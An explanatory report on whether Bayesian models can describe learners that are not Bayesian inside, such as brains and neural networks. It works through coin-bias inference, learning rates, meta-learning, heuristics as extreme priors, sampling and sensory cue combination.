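# Can Bayesian models describe learning systems that are not Bayesian inside, and how could this be tested?

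## What does it mean to approximate a learning system by a Bayesian model?

A Bayesian model describes a learner as assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world and revising them as data arrive, using Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. Psychologists have built such models of how people judge distances, learn words and infer causes. Neuroscientists apply them to the brain, and machine-learning researchers apply them to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. A brain learns largely by changing the strength of its synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. Neither process looks much like an explicit calculation with Bayes' rule, but the resulting behaviour is often close to what the rule prescribes. The claim that a system "approximates Bayesian inference" therefore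 needs careful interpretation.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose that someone tosses a coin ten times, gets seven heads, and wants the probability of heads on the next toss. Write $\theta$ for the coin's long-run rate of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the possible values of $\theta$ before any toss. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which favours no value over any other. The model also needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of $\theta$. If the tosses are independent, a particular sequence with $N_H$ heads and $N_T$ tails has probability $\theta^{N_H}(1-\theta)^{N_T}$. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probabilities of the values of $\theta$ after the data $d$:

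$$p(\theta \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{P(d)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $\theta$ and only makes the posterior add up to one. With seven heads and three tails, the posterior is $1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. It peaks at 0.70 and has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so $\theta$ is still quite uncertain after ten tosses.

To forecast the next toss, the model averages $\theta$ over the posterior. This average is the *posterior predictive* probability of heads, and Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, derive it for the uniform prior:

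$$P(\text{heads next} \mid d) = \frac{N_H + 1}{N_H + N_T + 2}$$

For the ten tosses, the forecast is 8/12, or about 0.667, slightly below the observed frequency of 0.70 because the uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail. This correction matters most when data are scarce. After a single toss that lands heads, the observed frequency is 1, and a learner that used it as a forecast would treat tails as impossible, whereas the Bayesian forecast for heads is 2/3. Only the numbers of heads and tails enter the formula, so the order of the tosses has no effect. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the posterior.

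The forecast of 8/12 depends on the uniform prior, and a Bayesian model gives no definite forecast until a prior is chosen. Griffiths and colleagues also use priors that favour fair coins, which have the same effect as adding imaginary tosses to the data. With five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails on top of the uniform prior, the same data give a forecast of 13/22, about 0.59. With a thousand of each, the forecast is 0.501, so the observed tosses barely move it from 0.5.

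To name a single value for the coin's bias, the learner needs a *loss function* as well as a posterior. The loss function specifies how bad each possible error is. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (Manning, Naecker and colleagues, 2023) defines the Bayes-optimal response as the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. If the loss is the squared error, that response is the posterior mean, here 8/12. If all errors are equally bad, however small, it is the posterior's peak, here 0.70. Other loss functions can change the response much more. In an example from *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* (Zednik and Jäkel), it can be right to reject a mushroom that is probably safe, because eating a poisonous one is far worse than throwing away an edible one. A prior, a likelihood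 and a loss function together make up a *Bayesian observer model*, which perception researchers usually call an ideal observer.

### Matching responses, states and updates

The weakest claim about a real system is *behavioural fit*, which means that its responses agree with those of a Bayesian observer model. A device fits the coin model if its forecasts match the model's after every possible sequence of tosses, such as 2/3 after one head in one toss and 8/12 after seven heads in ten. This holds whatever goes on inside the device, and some simple update rules produce these forecasts without using probability distributions.

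A stronger claim is that the system's internal states map onto posteriors. The coin shows why a correct forecast is not enough to establish this. One head in one toss and seven heads in ten tosses both lead to a forecast of two thirds, but the first posterior is broad and the second is fairly narrow. If the next toss is heads, the forecast therefore rises to 3/4 in the short sequence but only to 9/13, about 0.69, in the long one. A system that stored only the number 0.667 could match the Bayesian forecast before that toss in both cases, but it could not reliably make the right update afterwards because its state would not distinguish the two posteriors.

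A tape recorder is not a Bayesian learner, even though anyone can compute the posterior from its recording of all ten tosses. The claim about states therefore has content only if the mapping is reasonably simple, stays fixed from one occasion to the next, and picks out a state that the system's own responses depend on.

The most demanding claim is that when a new observation arrives, a process that carries out the update moves the system from the state that represents the old posterior to the state that represents the new one. This process need not look like Bayes' rule. For the coin, a device with a heads counter and a tails counter performs the exact update by adding one to a counter, provided that the counts represent the posterior and the forecast comes from them. By contrast, a device that stored the whole sequence and looked up its forecast in a printed table would give the same answers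 without updating anything like a posterior. In this report, a *Bayesian mechanism* is a system that has both the states and the updates.

A system with a perfect posterior could still respond badly if its loss function is unusual or its movements are imprecise.

### Marr's levels

Much of the literature sorts such claims by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. In Zednik and Jäkel's reading, researchers at the *computational* level study which function takes a system's inputs to its outputs and why that function suits the task. At the *algorithmic* level, they study the steps the system goes through. At the *implementational* level, they study where in the brain or other hardware those steps happen. For the coin, the function takes toss sequences to forecasts, the steps might be counting and dividing, and the hardware might be neurons, transistors or beads on a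 wire.

Behavioural fit belongs to the computational level, where Griffiths and colleagues place most Bayesian models of cognition. They accept that such a model is unlikely to predict that a response takes 450 milliseconds, or that it slows down when the stimulus moves to another part of the visual field. Claims about states and updates belong to the algorithmic level, and claims about which neurons hold the posterior belong to the implementational level. Responses and states are therefore described at different levels, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. Even at the computational level, a good fit is not enough to explain why a system behaves as it does. Zednik and Jäkel cite the philosopher David Danks's objection that people might behave optimally through historical accident or for want of alternatives, in which case they would not behave that way because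 it is optimal.

Marr's scheme fits artificial networks less neatly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because a list of weights and activations (the values the network's units take for a given input) helps describe both the steps and the machinery. Some cognitive scientists had already wanted to split the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. None of this affects the distinction between what a system does and how it does it, which is the part of the scheme that matters most for Bayesian models.

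Much of the field's history is a move from using Bayesian models as benchmarks for performance to using them as claims about what happens inside the brain. *Bayesian efficient coding* traces the core idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the nineteenth century treated perception as an inference from uncertain sensory evidence. In the twentieth century, vision researchers began to compute the best performance that a stimulus allows and to use it as a benchmark. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes an early case, in which Horace Barlow and colleagues calculated detection probability from the number of photons that the eye's receptors absorb, and compared the results with the responses of cells in the retina. Using an ideal observer as a benchmark for efficiency did not require believing that the eye computed it. Later experiments repeatedly found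 that people performed close to the benchmark. In an often-cited one, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) studied how people combine sight and touch, although, as Zednik and Jäkel note, the analysis used no prior and no loss function. In *The Bayesian brain* (2004), David Knill and Alexandre Pouget went from the evidence of near-optimal perception to a "Bayesian coding hypothesis", that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. This is a claim about internal states, but the behavioural experiments that prompted it had measured responses. Walker, Pohl and Denison (2022) accordingly treat the Bayesian brain hypothesis as a hypothesis about how the brain represents uncertainty, to be tested by experiments on neural representations.

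### How close is close enough

Real systems seldom match a Bayesian model exactly, so "well approximated" needs a measure of distance. For forecasts, a standard choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average extra cost of using one probability distribution when another is correct. If $p$ is the reference probability of heads and $q$ is the system's forecast, then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

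Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. If a system forecasts 0.70 after the seven heads and the Bayesian model forecasts 8/12, the heads term is $0.667 \times \log_2(0.952) = -0.0469$ and the tails term is $0.333 \times \log_2(1.111) = 0.0507$, so the divergence is about 0.004 bits. If the true probability of heads were 8/12, it would take about 270 tosses, on average, to accumulate one bit of evidence (a likelihood ratio of two to one) against the forecast of 0.70.

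That sounds like an excellent approximation, and for this one case it is. But 0.70 is also what a system would forecast if it simply reported the observed frequency of heads, and such a system behaves very differently elsewhere:

| Data | Bayesian forecast | Observed frequency | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 toss | 0.667 | 1.000 | infinite |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.004 |
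| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.00005 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.6996 | 0.7000 | under 0.000001 |

The divergence is infinite in the top row because the system gives tails zero probability while the Bayesian model gives it one in three. Whether the frequency-reporter is approximately Bayesian therefore depends on the range of tasks, which has to be specified. Its predictions nearly match the model's on long sequences with a mix of heads and tails, but the divergence can be infinite on short sequences.

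Ranking approximations by plain differences between forecasts can give a different order from ranking them by KL divergence, because a gap of 0.033 produces about seven times as many bits of divergence when the reference probability is 0.01 as it does in the coin example. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping them in the top row changes it from infinite to 0.58 bits. Two different posteriors can also give the same forecast. One head in one toss and seven heads in ten do so, which makes the divergence between forecasts zero, but the broad posterior diverges from the narrow one by about 0.53 bits when the narrow one is taken as correct. Claims about internal states therefore require comparing posteriors. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* does this by scoring an approximate posterior by its KL divergence from the exact one, with the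 approximation as the first argument.

KL divergence measures the size of an error but not its direction. The same textbook describes experiments that measure both. People see a marble drawn from one of two urns and judge which urn it came from. Researchers fit one coefficient for how strongly the answers depend on the marble and another for how strongly they depend on the prior odds of the urns. Bayes' rule requires both coefficients to equal one. The fitted coefficient for the marble is clearly below one, so people revise their judgement in the right direction but not far enough.

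The tolerance depends on the purpose. A gambler betting on one toss can ignore a gap of 0.004 bits, but a psychologist who wants to know whether a learner reports the observed frequency cannot, because that gap is what distinguishes the two accounts. A modeller can also widen the tolerance without noticing. Zednik and Jäkel describe a task in which people sort bars into a short category, averaging 10 cm, and a long one, averaging 12 cm. The categories are equally common and equally variable, so the ideal observer switches its answer sharply at 11 cm. Human responses usually change gradually around such a boundary. A modeller can close this gap by adding sensory noise to the likelihood, or close other gaps by altering the prior or the loss function. These changes may well be correct, but Zednik and Jäkel concede that there are no generally accepted standards for when to make them. If the modeller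 chooses them after seeing the data, a good fit is only weak evidence for the model.

### In what sense brains and networks are not Bayesian

Gradient descent, the usual training method for an artificial network, measures the error of the network's outputs and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. The method keeps one current setting of the weights and does not list rival hypotheses, multiply a prior by a likelihood for each, and rescale the results. Synapses in a brain likewise grow stronger or weaker with the activity around them, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. Shortcuts are to be expected when there are too many hypotheses to check one by one. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* gives the example of working out a three-dimensional scene from the flat image on the retina, where there are far too many possible scenes for any system to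 consider each.

Bayesian inference could still occur in the activations of a trained network. When the network reads a sequence of tosses, its weights stay fixed but its activations change with every toss. Those changes might track a posterior even though the training rule never computed one. The same textbook gives the example of a model neuron that adds up incoming spikes, each weighted by the strength of its synapse. Suppose each strength equals the logarithm of the ratio between that input's firing rates in two states of the world. If the neuron also starts from the right resting level, its voltage equals the logarithm of the posterior odds of those states. The neuron needs only addition to do this, but some other process has to set the strengths.

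Training can also give a network something like a prior. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) reports networks that acquired a Bayesian model's inductive biases, meaning its preferences among hypotheses before any data. These networks could then learn both from few examples and from large bodies of natural language, while standard Bayesian models and standard networks could each do only one of these. The networks still differed in kind from the Bayesian model, because many Bayesian models work on discrete symbols, such as the rules of a grammar, while networks work on lists of continuous numbers.

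## How can a mechanism that computes no probabilities act like Bayesian inference?

The coin forecast of 8/12 is an average over infinitely many possible biases, but a device can produce it with a little arithmetic per toss and no internal distribution. A mechanism can match Bayesian inference in several such ways, and these matches fail under different conditions.

### Correcting errors

Let $p$ be the forecast of heads after $n$ tosses, $N_H$ of them heads, so that $p = (N_H+1)/(n+2)$. Code the next toss $x$ as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Adding it to the counts gives

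$$p' = \frac{N_H + x + 1}{n+3} = \frac{(n+2)\,p + x}{n+3} = p + \frac{x-p}{n+3}$$

The device compares each toss with its forecast and corrects the forecast by a fraction of the error. This fraction, the *learning rate*, falls from 1/3 for the first toss to 1/13 for the eleventh. If the device starts with a forecast of 1/2, it makes exactly the same forecasts as the coin model. A prior that favours fair coins changes only the learning rates. For example, adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the uniform prior makes the rate $1/(n+13)$ after $n$ tosses.

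Such a device is Bayesian in its mechanism as well as its answers. Its forecast and its current rate together determine the numbers of heads and tails, so it is another form of the two-counter device in the previous section, which is also a Bayesian mechanism.

Whether a learning rate set only by the number of tosses can match Bayesian inference depends on the prior. For any prior over a fixed bias, the forecast after a head is the posterior average of $\theta^2$ divided by the posterior average of $\theta$, so the Bayesian learning rate is the posterior variance divided by $p(1-p)$. Under the uniform prior, the variance is $p(1-p)/(n+3)$, so the rate is $1/(n+3)$ and the mechanism only has to count tosses. But if coins come in two equally common kinds, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the rate for the third toss should be 0.11 after two heads and 0.36 after a head and a tail, because the head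 and tail cancel and return the learner to its prior. Both cases follow two tosses, so no schedule based only on the number of tosses can produce both rates.

Many models of learning use a simpler rule with a fixed rate $\alpha$, called a delta rule:

$$p' = p + \alpha(x-p)$$

A toss $k$ steps in the past then has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ in the forecast. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule has the right learning rate for a stable coin only at the eighth toss. Its forecast moves too little before that and too much afterwards. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the forecast keeps fluctuating around 0.7 indefinitely, with a standard deviation of about 0.105, which adds roughly 0.04 bits per toss to the expected log loss. The posterior's standard deviation is about 0.014 after 1,000 tosses.

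In a changing world, forgetting is useful, and a fixed rate can even be optimal. For a quantity observed through Gaussian noise, the textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* gives the Bayesian weight on a new observation as the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. If the quantity also takes a small random Gaussian step before each observation, every step restores some of the uncertainty that the last observation removed. The rate then settles at a constant $K$ that satisfies

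$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{\text{variance of a step}}{\text{variance of the noise}}$$

A fixed rate of 0.1 is thus the long-run Bayesian rate when the steps have about 1.1% of the variance of the noise.

Sudden changes are harder to handle with a constant learning rate, because a learner should respond quickly when the coin seems to have changed and then slow down again. Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, tested this on sequences of 380 binary observations in which the probability of a 1 jumped to a new random value about once every 75 observations. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the exact Bayesian solution, the delta rule fell about 10% short. A leaky count, which shrinks both counters by a constant factor before adding each observation, fell about 5% short.

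The leaky count is itself Bayesian in a slightly odd sense, since it gives the posterior predictive for a likelihood in which each old toss carries a power below one. *The Bayesian brain* derives a similar discount from a limit on how far a learner can afford to move from its prior:

$$q(s \mid x) \propto P(x \mid s)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, P(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $x$ is the data and $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving. At $\lambda = 1$, seven heads and three tails count as 3.5 and 1.5, and the forecast probability of heads drops from 0.667 to 0.643. The chapter derives this result without assuming a particular algorithm.

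Foucault and Meyniel were mainly interested in small recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one observation to the next. The networks had 11 recurrent units and used *gating*, in which some activations multiply others, so that the current state controls how strongly a new input changes it. They were trained to predict the next observation and reached 99% of optimal with their weights frozen. Their effective learning rate (the change in forecast divided by the error) jumped after a change point and then fell, almost exactly as in the Bayesian solution. Networks without gating were six times as far from optimal, and those without connections between units were four times as far.

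Foucault and Meyniel then fitted a linear formula to the networks' activations. It recovered the precision of the optimal posterior, meaning how narrow it was, with a correlation of 0.82 on new data, even though they had trained the networks only to predict. To test whether the networks used this quantity, they altered the activations to shift the decoded precision without changing the current forecast. The next learning rate changed in proportion. The same intervention had no reliable effect in networks without gating, without connections between units, or without trained recurrent weights.

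This is much more than a match in forecasts, but it is not a full posterior, because a forecast and a precision do not determine a distribution. When observations suggest a change, for example, the exact posterior can have two peaks, one for each explanation of what happened. The networks also handled sequences with more structure than flips of a single coin. When the probability of a 1 depended on the previous observation, newly trained networks reached 98% of optimal, and linear formulas recovered both underlying probabilities at once with correlations of 0.97. But networks trained on the simpler sequences did much worse on these, so their ability to adapt within a sequence came from the kind of sequences they had trained on.

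### Training on prediction

Training on prediction pushes a learner towards Bayesian forecasts for a general reason. Suppose a trainer draws a task $\theta$ at random from a distribution $P(\theta)$, generates a sequence from that task, and repeats this with a new task each time. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because the learner practises adapting to different tasks instead of learning a single one. At each step the learner incurs the *log loss*, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the observation that occurred.

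Consider all the training sequences that begin with a particular history $h$. Tasks that rarely produce $h$ rarely appear among them, so the tasks behind these sequences occur in the proportions $P(\theta \mid h)$, the posterior. The next observation is therefore heads with probability

$$p_h = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, P(\text{heads} \mid \theta, h)$$

which is the posterior predictive. A learner that forecasts $q$ after this history pays, on average,

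$$-p_h \log q - (1-p_h)\log(1-q) = H(p_h) + D(p_h \,\|\, q)$$

The term $H(p_h)$ is the unavoidable loss that remains when $q = p_h$, and $D$ is the KL divergence. To see that $D$ cannot be negative, take natural logarithms and use $\ln u \le u - 1$, which holds with equality only at $u = 1$:

$$D(p_h \,\|\, q) = -\sum_x p_h(x) \ln\frac{q(x)}{p_h(x)} \;\ge\; -\sum_x p_h(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p_h(x)} - 1\right) = 0$$

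The loss has a unique minimum at $q = p_h$. If the learner can choose its forecast for each history separately, the total loss is lowest when the forecast equals the posterior predictive after every history that training can produce.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, prove this for whole sequences at once and describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule. If a trainer draws coin biases uniformly, on average one sequence in 1,320 begins with any given ordering of seven heads and three tails, and 8/12 of those continue with heads. A learner that only recorded what followed each history would come to forecast heads with that probability. Its forecast would match Bayesian inference because of how the trainer generated the data.

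The optimal forecaster also adapts quickly. It gives any sequence at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true task $\theta^*$ gives it, because its average includes $\theta^*$. Its total loss is therefore at most $\log_2 (1/P(\theta^*))$ bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the task. With a thousand equally likely tasks, the difference is at most about ten bits, however long the sequence is.

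All this describes a network at the minimum of its loss, which a real network may not reach. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) makes the result conditional on the network being able to represent the distribution of its training sequences. A large enough network can in principle, but it may have to be very large. Foucault and Meyniel extrapolated that a network without gating would need more than 10,000 units to match their network of 11 gated units. The condition also concerns the sequences actually drawn, so if there are too few, a powerful network could lower its training loss by memorising them instead of learning the underlying distribution.

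Optimisation is another gap, because gradient descent may not find a good setting of the weights even if one exists. The proof also doesn't constrain the forecast on inputs outside training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) found that every model it tested got worse on sequences longer than those in training. And if the real task comes from outside the training distribution, even a perfect minimiser has the wrong prior. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the trained network as nearly indistinguishable from an explicit Bayesian predictor. The "nearly" covers all of these gaps, and their size in a transformer has to be measured.

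A very small network shows how a perfect match on familiar inputs can hide a missing piece. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, consider one unit that adds up weighted binary features and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the features are independent within each of two classes, the right weights make its output exactly the posterior probability of the first class, $y=1$. The weight for feature $j$ has to be

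$$w_j = \log\frac{P(x_j=1 \mid y=1)}{P(x_j=1 \mid y=0)} - \log\frac{P(x_j=0 \mid y=1)}{P(x_j=0 \mid y=0)}$$

Gradient descent can find this number without estimating any of the four probabilities in it, but different sets of probabilities give the same weight. Suppose that a feature occurs in 80% of the first class and 50% of the second, and that the classes are equally common. The posterior for the first class is 0.62 when the feature is present and 0.29 when it is absent. These posteriors are the same if the feature occurs in 50% of the first class and 20% of the second, and the first class makes up 39% of cases. But if someone forgets to record the feature, the correct answer is 0.50 in the first situation and 0.39 in the second. The unit's weights are the same in both situations, so they cannot determine which answer is correct. A Bayesian model that kept the prior and likelihood separate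 would leave the feature out and use the prior.

Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant also discuss *amortised inference*, in which a network does the computation for inference during training and reuses the result. Training improves the network's answers most for the questions that come up often. One such network, with only two hidden units, answered questions like those in its training much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of a general-purpose implementation of Bayes' rule would not depend on which question it was given.

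### Networks that never saw a probability

The log-loss argument still assumes that forecasts are scored as probabilities. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) tested how well ordinary networks learn probabilistic inference when the feedback on each trial is only the correct answer. The nine tasks were modelled on perception experiments, such as combining two cues to a position or deciding whether two signals have a common cause. The inputs were simulated neurons with noisy spike counts, and each input's reliability varied from trial to trial. For tasks with a continuous answer, they trained the networks on squared error, which the posterior mean minimises by the same kind of argument as above. For tasks with categories, they used a loss that is minimised by the posterior probability of each class.

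Cue combination shows why this can be simple. Under a flat prior, the best estimate is the average of the preferred positions of the neurons in both groups, with each neuron weighted by its spike count. If one cue produces 30 spikes centred on position 10 and the other produces 10 spikes centred on position 14, the estimate is 11. The more reliable cue gets three times the weight because it produces three times the spikes, so the network doesn't need to compute a variance. This formula is only approximate under the noisier conditions of Orhan and Ma's main simulations, where they computed the optimal estimate numerically.

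In all nine tasks the networks came close to optimal, while comparison models that ignored reliability did much worse wherever reliability mattered. To test generalisation, Orhan and Ma trained a network on just 50 examples in which the two cues were always equally reliable, then tested it on cues whose reliabilities differed by up to a factor of five in either direction. Its error was 10.9% above the optimum, and it shifted weight between the cues correctly. They attribute this success partly to the task, since scaling both inputs together leaves the right answer unchanged, and partly to how the network tends to behave outside its training range. The network therefore handled a real change in uncertainty without retraining, but the test was fairly easy.

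Orhan and Ma also checked whether the hidden units encoded the width of the posterior, which the cue task does not require as an output. They froze a trained hidden layer, connected it to a new network with a third cue, and trained only the rest. The combined network weighted the three cues almost optimally, so the hidden layer had preserved information about the width. It is less clear whether the original network used this information, because Orhan and Ma expect it to be recoverable quite generally. Even a small number of random combinations of the inputs tend to preserve it.

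Orhan and Ma also compared how networks and animals learn. They trained a network on the same sequence of trials as a monkey in a categorisation task. The network reproduced the monkey's learning curve, and the same two suboptimal rules best described both learners' choices in the same order. The network's learning rate had been fitted to the monkey's curve, so the order of the rules is the more interesting result. The same approach failed for people, who learned faster than the networks. The human participants had received instructions and seen examples beforehand, which may explain part of the gap. But the whole network also has to be retrained when the number of distractors in a search task or the length of a delay in a memory task changes, while people adapt to such changes without effort.

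### Heuristics as extreme priors

Some shortcuts match a Bayesian model because someone has chosen the model to fit them. For example, three cues might be used to predict which of two football teams will win. The team on the left is higher in the league, a cue that is right 80% of the time. The team on the right has scored more goals lately, which is right 70% of the time, and is playing at home, which is right 60% of the time. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each team and picks the team on the right, two to one. *Take-the-best* checks the cues in order of accuracy and stops at the first one that separates the teams, so it picks the team on the left. Neither rule takes into account how the cues overlap, although league position and recent goals clearly do.

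Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) derive both rules from Bayesian versions of linear regression in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. Regression predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the cues, $\sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is +1 if cue $j$ favours the left team, −1 if it favours the right team and 0 for a tie. For tallying, they give each weight a Gaussian prior of width $\eta$ centred on zero, then remove the half with the wrong sign because they assume the learner already knows which team each cue favours.

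Now let $\eta$ shrink. The prior confines all the weights to a range so narrow that the training data fit about equally well anywhere inside it. The posterior keeps the shape of the prior, and its mean for every weight approaches

$$\eta\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\eta$$

with the sign the learner assumed. All the weights become tiny, but they become equal, and since only the sign of the sum decides the prediction, their size is irrelevant. What is left is tallying. At the other extreme, as $\eta$ grows without limit, the model becomes ordinary regression with the signs fixed.

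Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that suppresses the effect of correlations between cues. The model makes one copy of the outcome for each cue and predicts every copy from all the cues, but the prior shrinks every weight except the one linking a copy to its own cue. As those weights approach zero, each copy comes to depend only on its own cue, with a weight that reflects that cue's accuracy. If the model follows the copy with the largest output, it behaves like take-the-best. If it takes a vote across the copies instead, it behaves like a form of tallying that learns the direction of each cue from the data. Both heuristics therefore ignore correlations because of the prior, but they differ because of a decision rule that Parpart and colleagues specify separately.

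These results helped to explain the old puzzle of why heuristics sometimes predict better than regression despite using less information. In a house-price dataset, take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 training cases and worse with 100. On the Bayesian account, regression with no prior fits a small sample too closely, and the heuristic does better because it is an extreme version of a sensible prior. A moderate version of that prior should do better still. Parpart and colleagues found this in all 20 datasets they took from earlier work on heuristics, whatever the size of the training sample. *Robust priors for regularized regression* introduces a method based on this idea, which shrinks the regression weights towards the heuristic's solution by an adjustable amount.

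The equivalence is weak as a claim about how a person or a machine works. In a similar limit for the coin, the prior contains infinitely many imaginary tosses, half heads and half tails, and the Bayesian forecast stays at 0.5 whatever the real tosses show. A broken device that always outputs 0.5 agrees with Bayesian inference in this sense. The half-ridge model, as Parpart and colleagues call their version for tallying, also ignores the training data completely in the limit, even though learning from data was the reason for calling a system Bayesian. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses heuristics as a less demanding substitute for a moderate prior, or combines all the information with a moderate prior and only looks as if it uses heuristics.

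### A few samples in place of a distribution

A system also doesn't need to represent a probability distribution if it can draw occasional samples from it. Suppose the posterior probability is 0.7 that option A is correct and 0.3 that option B is. A Bayesian who wants to be right as often as possible always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. A system that draws one possible state of the world from the posterior for each choice, and acts as if it were true, chooses A only 70% of the time. It is right 58% of the time, since $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$.

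If the system takes three draws and follows the majority, it chooses A with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$ and is right with probability $0.784 \times 0.7 + 0.216 \times 0.3$, about 0.61. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula for accuracy as $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the posterior probability of the more likely option and $q$ is the chance that the majority favours it.

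| Posterior for the likelier option | One sample | Majority of three | Always the likelier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Average, all values from 0.5 to 1 equally likely | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A posterior of 0.7 is close to the worst case for deciding from one sample. At 0.55, even the best choice is hardly better than a guess, and at 0.90, one sample usually picks the more probable option. On average, the first sample raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.67, two thirds of the possible gain.

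If samples take time, stopping early can be better overall. Suppose a correct choice earns a point, a mistake loses one, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample. Deciding from one sample then earns an average of 0.33 points in six units of time, while deciding from three earns 0.40 points in eight units, a lower rate. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best under these payoffs whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. Letting the system stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead hardly changes this conclusion.

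The calculation takes for granted that the system can draw from the posterior in the first place, which Vul and colleagues assume and do not explain. Memory offers one way to do it. A learner that has seen many coins could recall, at random, a past coin whose first ten tosses matched the present ones, and predict whatever that coin did next. If it has met coins in the proportions given by the prior, this is a genuine draw from the posterior predictive, and the learner has calculated nothing. Exact matches are rare in practice. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant describe a network that relaxes the requirement by storing examples $z_j$ drawn from the prior and activating each one according to its similarity to the present stimulus $x$. If the similarity is proportional to the likelihood, the network's normalised output is

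$$\frac{\sum_j f(z_j)\, P(x \mid z_j)}{\sum_j P(x \mid z_j)}$$

which approaches the posterior average of any chosen quantity $f$ as the number of stored examples grows.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that uses only one or two samples is still Bayesian. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, quoted by Vul and colleagues, would accept a model that needed 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but regard one that needs only two as a different kind of theory. Psychologists have used such models to explain why human judgements vary. The models produce a distinctive pattern of answers. In a large group of one-sample responders facing the 0.7 problem, 70% choose A, so the proportions of answers across the group match the posterior, although no single answer shows it. If one member were asked repeatedly and drew a fresh sample each time, the answers would vary, whereas a Bayesian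 maximiser would say A every time.

The difference is more serious when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the mushroom from the previous section is safe with probability 0.95, and that eating a safe one gains one point while eating a poisonous one loses a hundred. Eating it has an expected value of about −4 points, so the Bayesian refuses. A one-sample system eats it 95% of the time. A three-sample system refuses if even one sample is poisonous, but it still eats the mushroom 86% of the time because all three samples are usually safe. The two-option calculations of Vul and colleagues do not extend to payoffs like these, because they cover only mistakes that lose nothing or lose as much as a correct choice gains.

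## How closely do people and animals follow Bayesian predictions?

Human behaviour comes closest to Bayesian predictions when people combine several sensory signals about one quantity, such as the size of an object they can both see and touch. The match is rougher when people report their confidence. When they state probabilities as numbers, their answers often break the rules of probability theory. Many of these failures go in the same direction across sessions and experiments, and models that relax or replace Bayes' rule can predict a good part of them.

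### Combining two cues

Suppose that vision gives an estimate $x_1$ of an object's size and touch gives an estimate $x_2$. Assume that both are right on average and that their errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. If the prior favours no size over any other, the posterior for the true size $s$ is proportional to the product of the two likelihoods:

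$$p(s \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x_1-s)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} - \frac{(x_2-s)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $s$, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its peak, which is a weighted average of the two estimates:

$$\hat{s} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad w_2 = 1 - w_1$$

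The coefficient of $s^2$ gives the posterior variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability, which is the inverse of its variance. If the standard deviations are 1 mm for vision and 2 mm for touch, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 mm². If the visual estimate is 50 mm and the touch estimate is 55 mm, the best combined estimate is 51 mm. Its standard deviation is 0.89 mm, 11% lower than for vision alone. A plain average of the two cues would have a variance of 1.25 mm², so it would be less precise than vision alone.

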